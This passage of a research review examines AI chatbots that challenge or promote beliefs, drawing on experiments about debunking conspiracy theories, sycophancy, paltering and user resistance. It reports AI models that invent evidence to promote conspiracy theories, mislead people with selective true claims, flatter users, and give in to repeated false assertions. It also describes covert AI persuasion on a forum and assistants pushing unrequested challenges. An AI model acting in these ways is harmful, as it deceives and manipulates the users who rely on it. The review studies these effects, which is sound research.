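They also worry that people who leave angry may hold their belief more firmly and may come to resent AI in general. DiGiuseppe and Robison's results make the second worry plausible, although in their study the damage came from a warning about bias, not from the conversation itself.

Costello and colleagues could answer with the results in *Just the Facts*, where the version of the dialogue without arguments worked much less well. Random assignment gives every version a similar mix of people who admire the AI and people who despise it, so admiration can't explain that gap. Labeling the AI as human also made no detectable difference in Boissin and colleagues' study.

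This is a good answer to the claim that researchers have mistaken the cause of the average effect, but it doesn't explain as well why some people don't respond. Arguments may work mainly on people who already find the machine credible, which would also produce a large average effect that disappears without arguments. The relationship between trust and belief change suggests this is partly true.

A researcher could combine the two approaches fairly easily by using the transcripts to write questions about whether people see an AI as naive, partisan or expert, asking those questions before a new experiment, and checking whether the answers predict who resists. The AI could then address the objection directly with a random half of the people who consider it naive, for example by admitting early on that governments have lied and explaining why a particular document is still trustworthy.

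### Arguing back and walking out

Resistance is easier to observe in behaviour than in questionnaires. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) gave people a chatbot that argued for more or less public spending. People tended to move towards the chatbot's position when it matched their values and away from it when it didn't. A third of conservatives resisted the chatbot arguing for cuts that liberals favoured, and some people moved further in their original direction. The study calls this a backfire effect, but ordinary noise in people's answers could produce the same shifts.

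Leaving is the most direct way to restore one's freedom. In the first *Just the Facts* experiment, only 38 of 1,328 people left after starting the conversation, and the share did not differ significantly between versions, even though some announced a persuasive aim or a debate. Dropout was a bigger problem in the experiment about the assassination attempt on Trump.

Many people dropped out of Boissin and colleagues' study, including 47.5% of those who expected an expert and 42.7% of those who expected an AI. The lower dropout rate for the AI label is the only result that fits the idea that people would rather argue with a machine, though they may have left for other reasons. The difference in dropout could also have hidden an advantage for the AI label, because if the people who most hate conceding to a human left early, those who remained in the expert group would have been easier to persuade.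 But when Boissin and colleagues counted everyone who left as unchanged, persuasion still did not differ between the labels.

Low dropout in a paid survey is weak evidence that people don't mind being challenged, because those who leave usually lose their payment. A user annoyed by a free assistant can switch to another without losing any money.

### Challenges that nobody asked for

People who open debunkbot.com choose to have their beliefs challenged. The page invites them to "Test your beliefs against an AI" and asks whether they will change their minds. Dollman thinks this sets up a contest that visitors win by not changing their minds, and that the name DebunkBot implies that what they are about to say is nonsense. Even a challenge that people choose can therefore encourage resistance.

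Participants in the experiments are in a different position. Those in *Just the Facts*, for example, did not ask to be challenged and signed up without knowing that the survey was about conspiracy theories. But they had just answered a researcher's questions about their beliefs, so a reply on the same subject was hardly an intrusion.

An everyday assistant could challenge people with much less warning. Suppose someone asks for help with a quiz about space travel and says in passing that the moon landing was faked. The assistant could write the quiz without comment, write it with a short correction, or stop to argue. According to reactance theory, users will resist more as the assistant interferes more, because they expect to decide what the conversation is about. None of these experiments tested that situation, so they don't show whether a 12-point effect would persist there.

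The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of unrequested help. *Beyond Standard Defaults*, a paper on consumer choice, describes unsolicited product recommendations as a possible trigger of reactance when shoppers see them as attempts to limit their choice. In a 2023 experiment on smart thermostats, *Don't touch that dial*, people reported more anger and negative thoughts when the device changed the temperature without explaining why. The wording of the message also affected how much they felt the device threatened their freedom. By analogy, an assistant might cause less annoyance if it explained why it was raising an objection, but changing a room's temperature is very different from challenging a belief.

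Wardle and colleagues describe a project in which researchers used LLMs to try to persuade members of the Reddit forum r/changemyview, without their consent and against the forum's rules. Members post opinions there so that other people will argue with them, but they hadn't invited a machine to do so. Because the project concealed the AI, it can't show how people react when an assistant they know to be an AI starts an argument.

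A direct test would randomly assign regular users of an assistant to one of three settings. When a user mentioned a false belief, the assistant would either correct it at once, ask whether the user wanted to hear the evidence against it, or leave it alone unless the user asked. Researchers would measure how pressured users felt, what they believed, and whether they were still using the assistant and mentioning such beliefs to it a month later. The later measures matter because an assistant that corrects every false belief could change users' minds in the first week but drive away those who most need correction.

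## Whether an AI's challenge favours true beliefs

In nearly all the debunking experiments, researchers chose a false belief and told the AI to argue against it, so any fall in belief counted as an improvement. But the same AI might have been just as persuasive arguing for the false belief, in which case accuracy improved because the researchers chose a false belief to target.

### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

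*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and took part only if they rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to an AI that argued against the theory (debunking) or for it (promotion). They allowed the AI to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false and 2% true, so debunking was nearly always the accurate side.

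| LLM | Change in belief after promotion | Change in belief after debunking | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| 2. GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| 3. GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| 4. Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| 4. Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| 4. Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
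| 4. GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | Lower | 3.6% |

In the first two experiments, promoting the theory and debunking it changed belief by about the same amount. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations.

The study had no control conversation. This doesn't affect the gap between the two groups, about 26 points in the first experiment, but it makes it harder to tell whether promotion or debunking had the larger effect. If belief would have fallen by one point anyway, for example, then promotion raised it by 14.6 points and debunking lowered it by 11.1.

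Debunking did produce more very large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points towards the debunking AI's side, and 7% moved that far towards the promoting AI's side. This may be partly because people started at 55 on the scale on average, so they had more room to fall than to rise.

In the first two experiments, participants also rated the promoting AI more highly than the debunking AI. They said it gave them more new information, argued better and was more collaborative, and they considered it no more biased. One likely reason is that they already found the theory partly credible, so the promoting AI was agreeing with them. In a pooled analysis of all four experiments, however, ratings were higher for debunking, so the difference in ratings is less certain than the effects on belief.

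The harm was reversible, at least within the session. After the AI had promoted a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it might have misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. One participant's belief that the government uses chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10. But people misled by a chatbot in ordinary life won't usually get an admission and a point-by-point rebuttal minutes later.

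In the fourth experiment, people also wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking lowered the proportion who would publish a post supporting the theory by 24 percentage points and raised the proportion who would publish one against it by 22 points. Promotion by Claude, Gemini or Grok raised the proportion of supportive posts by only 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than what they privately believe. If real posts follow the same pattern, debunking would have more effect than promotion on what people spread, even though it had no advantage in changing what they believed.

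### What an accuracy requirement changes

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues no longer let GPT-4o invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked about as well as before, but the effect of promotion fell by roughly two-thirds.

In about 15% of conversations in the promotion group, the AI didn't really argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the others, promotion kept about 64% of its earlier effect. By a rough calculation, weaker arguments account for a little over half of the total reduction in promotion's effect, and the AI's failure to promote the theory accounts for the rest.

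The third experiment used a separate sample, about 11 years younger on average than those in the first two, so the comparison with them is not randomised. But debunking had the same effect as before, which suggests that the new participants weren't simply harder to persuade.

An AI can mislead people with accurate statements, a practice called paltering. For example, it can mention that a suspect once met an intelligence officer but leave out that thousands of other people had too. When an AI promoted a theory but was required to be truthful, belief in the theory rose by 5.1 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Someone fact-checking each claim in those conversations would find little to correct.

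GPT-5.2 behaved much like a truth-constrained LLM without being instructed to be accurate. When told to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Developers can therefore build an LLM that mostly resists such instructions, but the other three LLMs in that experiment complied in 88% to 97% of conversations.

### Persuasiveness and accuracy

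A similar problem can arise when nobody intends to deceive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* covers conversations between 76,977 British adults and 19 LLMs on 707 political issues. An automated check rated 81% of 466,769 claims accurate, but the changes that made an LLM more persuasive tended to make it less accurate.

| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
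| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | +3.5 points | −12.5 percentage points |
| Selecting the reply predicted to persuade best (open-source LLMs) | +2.3 points | −2.2 percentage points |
| Training on examples of persuasive conversations (open-source LLMs) | No significant change | +4.9 percentage points |

Telling the LLM to focus on facts and evidence, the most persuasive strategy, also made its claims less accurate. In the newer GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. That version made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under this instruction and fewer than 10 under the others, so people heard more true claims as well as more false ones (roughly 16 true and 10 false, instead of at most 8 true and 2 false).

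The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one LLM to fabricate information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use information. This was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. In the later comparison with expert human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

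Fabrication does seem to help an AI promote conspiracy theories. The truth-constrained GPT-4o made almost as many checkable claims per conversation as the standard one (12.0 against 12.6), but it was much less effective at promoting them. The topics may explain the difference. An LLM has less need to invent arguments about a political issue, because there are usually good true ones on both sides, whereas the best available evidence for a faked moon landing is likely to be invented.

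*Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power* discusses a worry raised by the philosopher Ari Deller. We normally treat being convinced by an argument as some evidence that the argument is good. If LLMs optimised for persuasion produce a large share of the arguments people meet, many convincing arguments will be bad, and being convinced will no longer be much evidence that an argument is good.

### Whether people notice that the AI is wrong

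People might protect themselves by learning which assistants to trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 questions alone, on subjects such as physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an AI. In the first four discussions, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded participants in the fifth.

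When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the two were about equally persuasive, at 38% and 48%. True answers had an advantage only among people who were already very confident. Jones and colleagues chose hard questions, with an average of 47% correct in a preliminary test, so people might notice errors more easily on familiar subjects. But people who believe a conspiracy theory, like the participants without feedback, rarely find out whether they are right.

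In a combined analysis of their four experiments, Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to move towards either true or false beliefs, so trust does not make an AI's challenge favour the truth. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) also reports that LLMs can outperform paid humans at both truthful and deceptive persuasion.

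### Arguing against whatever the person thinks

An assistant could try to avoid taking sides by always presenting the case against the user's view, as a consider-the-opposite prompt does. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, tried this on moral questions with no agreed answer. They asked 130 people in Japan to judge two versions of the trolley problem, one about diverting the trolley with a switch and the other about pushing a man off a footbridge. Each person then watched a recording of ChatGPT writing a case against their judgment, read the case aloud and judged again. In the switch version, 32% reversed their judgment, compared with 37% in the footbridge version.

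Some participants might have reversed their judgment anyway, and the study had no comparison group that simply answered twice. A reversal could also be small. On the six-point scale, moving from 3 ("somewhat inappropriate") to 4 ("somewhat appropriate") counted as one. People who had found the judgment difficult were more likely to switch. Older adults switched somewhat more often than students, though the difference was not quite significant. Tamura and colleagues had not preregistered the study.

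If about a third of people do give way whichever side they start on, a policy of always arguing the opposite is a poor way to spread true beliefs. Suppose a share p of users are right about something. The AI talks a share b of them out of the truth, and talks a share a of the others into it. Then

share right afterwards = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

If a challenge changes the minds of a fraction a of the people who are wrong and a fraction b of those who are right, accuracy improves only if a/b is greater than p/(1 − p), where p is the fraction who were right beforehand. With a and b both at one-third, a group that is 30% right becomes 43% right, but a group that is 80% right drops to 60%. For accuracy to improve in the second group, the people who are wrong must be more than four times as likely to change their minds as those who are right. An assistant that challenges every opinion would face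 this problem, which debunking experiments avoid by selecting people whose belief is almost certainly false.

### When nobody asks the assistant to challenge

By default, AI assistants are more likely to agree with people than to argue with them, a tendency called sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading LLMs affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or other harms.

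Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, had 3,285 people discuss political topics such as gun control with chatbots. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones made them less so. One-sided facts caused most of this effect, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased, but thought the disagreeable ones were highly biased, so they may not choose an assistant that challenges them.

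Researchers had told those chatbots to flatter or to disagree. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, also tested an unmodified LLM, GPT-5.1. They asked 557 people to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was "all even numbers", but many people think of a narrower one, such as "even numbers that go up by two". After each guess, the AI supplied another sequence that fitted the real rule.

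| How the AI chose sequences | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the guess | 29.5% |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| Its own way, told to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% |
| Its own way, no special instruction | 5.9% |

Batista and Griffiths show that even a rational person would go wrong if they didn't know the AI was choosing examples to fit their guess. In an invented case, 10 sequences fit the narrow rule and 100 fit the real one, and someone thinks the two rules equally likely. The AI offers 8-10-12, which fits both. If the person assumes the AI picked at random from the sequences that fit the real rule, 8-10-12 is ten times as probable if the narrow rule is the real one, so their confidence in the narrow rule rises from 50% to 91%. But the AI would have picked a sequence like this whichever rule was true, so the person has learned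 nothing about which rule is right.

Across many users, the gains in confidence cancel out:

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

Here h is any possible rule, d₀ is the original evidence, and d₁ is the example chosen to fit the user's guess. People who guessed different rules each become more confident in their own guess, but as a group they are no closer to the truth.

Examples chosen at random, without regard to the user's guess, worked about twice as well as examples chosen to contradict it. On this task, choosing examples independently of the user's opinion seems to have mattered more than opposing it. However, more people in the random group dropped out before giving a final confidence rating. The default assistant did worse than random examples, but none of the groups worked without an AI, so the results don't show whether it was worse than no assistant.

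*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include a group without AI, and its results are more encouraging. The 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Before each decision, they said which way they were leaning. The ordinary assistant gave 63% more arguments for that leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the assistant than without it. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted that the assistant would leave participants further apart.

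The assistant also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with correct answers. Making it more sycophantic made people's views converge less, but did not leave them further apart than without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery, allow for it, and learn from the facts that come with it.

An assistant that discusses an investment can mention risks the user had overlooked. In the number game, it could only add another example, and the choice of example was biased. A user's confidence can rise in both situations, so the rise does not show whether the assistant has helped.

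A friendly manner may make an AI assistant more sycophantic. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* reports that when users stated a false belief, LLMs trained to be warm had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the original versions. Removing most of the friendliness from debunking dialogues did not reduce their effect, so a developer might lose little by making a debunking assistant more businesslike.

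### Repeating a false claim until the AI agrees

A believer can also argue back, and an assistant inclined to agree might give way. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in *Scientific Reports* in which Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues wrote 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", and repeated each one 50 times in a single conversation with each of seven LLMs. The share of replies that affirmed the false statement ranged from 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (4 of 5,000 replies) to 12.3% for GPT-3.5.

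GPT-3.5 affirmed 3 of the 100 false statements the first time and 18 by the fiftieth time. Some LLMs switched between accepting and rejecting the same statement. Among the newer LLMs in the test, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest rate, 3.1%, and the others stayed below 1.5%. The count also included replies that rejected the statement but introduced another significant falsehood, so it slightly overstates how often the LLMs accepted the statements.

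Kelley reports in *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* that four of the seven AI models tested corrected all of their errors when shown their own replies in a new conversation. All seven did worse on obscure topics, which is a concern for debunking because many conspiracy theories are obscure.

These are old LLMs, and few people would repeat one sentence 50 times. In newer tests about films and novels, which a researcher describes in The Laconia Daily Sun, LLMs still differed in how well they resisted falsehoods. Claude resisted best, followed by Grok and ChatGPT, with Gemini and DeepSeek further behind.

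### What a designer can do about it

An instruction to use only accurate arguments is easy to add, and in Costello and colleagues' experiments it did not detectably weaken debunking. But it only limits the LLM to claims that are accurate according to its own information, which may be out of date, as when an AI denied that Charlie Kirk had been murdered. To prevent paltering (misleading people with true statements), the instruction would also have to cover the overall impression, for example by requiring the AI to mention the best evidence on the other side. None of these experiments tested such a rule.

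Showing sources could give users some of the outside feedback that helped Jones and colleagues' participants. Sources help only if users open them, though, and a link can support a claim that is true but misleading. Developers can also warn users. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) used a general warning that LLMs can have motives beyond giving accurate information, and a specific one that told people which side the AI was instructed to argue. The specific warning gives users a reason to look for what the AI has left out. Either warning could also make users resist an AI that is right.

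Researchers also need to test assistants on true beliefs, in case an AI dialogue makes people more doubtful in general, as reflection tasks and some prebunking games may have done. A better experiment would include true conspiracies such as MK Ultra and well-supported but surprising facts, without telling the AI which claims are true or which side to take. Researchers would measure how well participants distinguish true claims from false ones. A good assistant would raise belief in the true claims and lower it in the false ones.

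Someone also has to choose which beliefs to challenge. Rand and colleagues' list of their own AI dialogue studies includes conspiracy theories, vaccines, voting, charitable giving and attitudes towards Muslims. The studies use much the same method, although only some of the topics involve a factual error. Wardle and colleagues call for an independent advisory board to help assess the ethics of trying to persuade people on a given topic. A board could review research projects one at a time, but a company's assistant discusses every topic, so it would need a general rule, such as challenging only factual claims that strong evidence contradicts. Even that rule leaves hard cases, like the origin of COVID-19.

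### The autonomy objection

Some critics would object to using AI to correct people's opinions, however accurate the AI is. They would argue that people have a right to make up their own minds, and that a company that does this to its users treats them as problems to fix. The company would also have the same influence over millions of people at once. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, a 2026 paper on training AI systems to follow written values, lists epistemic autonomy as one of those values. Undisclosed nudging and epistemic paternalism (roughly, managing people's beliefs for their own good) both violate it.

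The usual reply is that giving someone reasons differs from controlling them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness or understanding, from rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. For example, a friend who explains how the Apollo flag stayed up does not violate anyone's autonomy. Leaving a user's belief unchallenged isn't neutral either if the assistant otherwise supplies mostly arguments for what the user already thinks.

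This reply applies only when the debunking AI is honest and people know what it is trying to do. On honesty, *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that rewarding an AI purely for good outcomes would teach it to deceive users for their own good. It calls sycophancy and paternalism "mirror images" because both involve deception, for approval in the first case and for results in the second. The 2024 dialogues did not meet the second condition, though they probably could have, because a later version that announced its aim worked about as well.

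People should also be able to decline the conversation, which matters more for an everyday assistant than for a paid survey. On a question like the trolley problem, the AI can't justify its challenge as correcting a mistake. It can still offer an argument the person hasn't considered, but it has no obvious reason to offer only arguments against their view.
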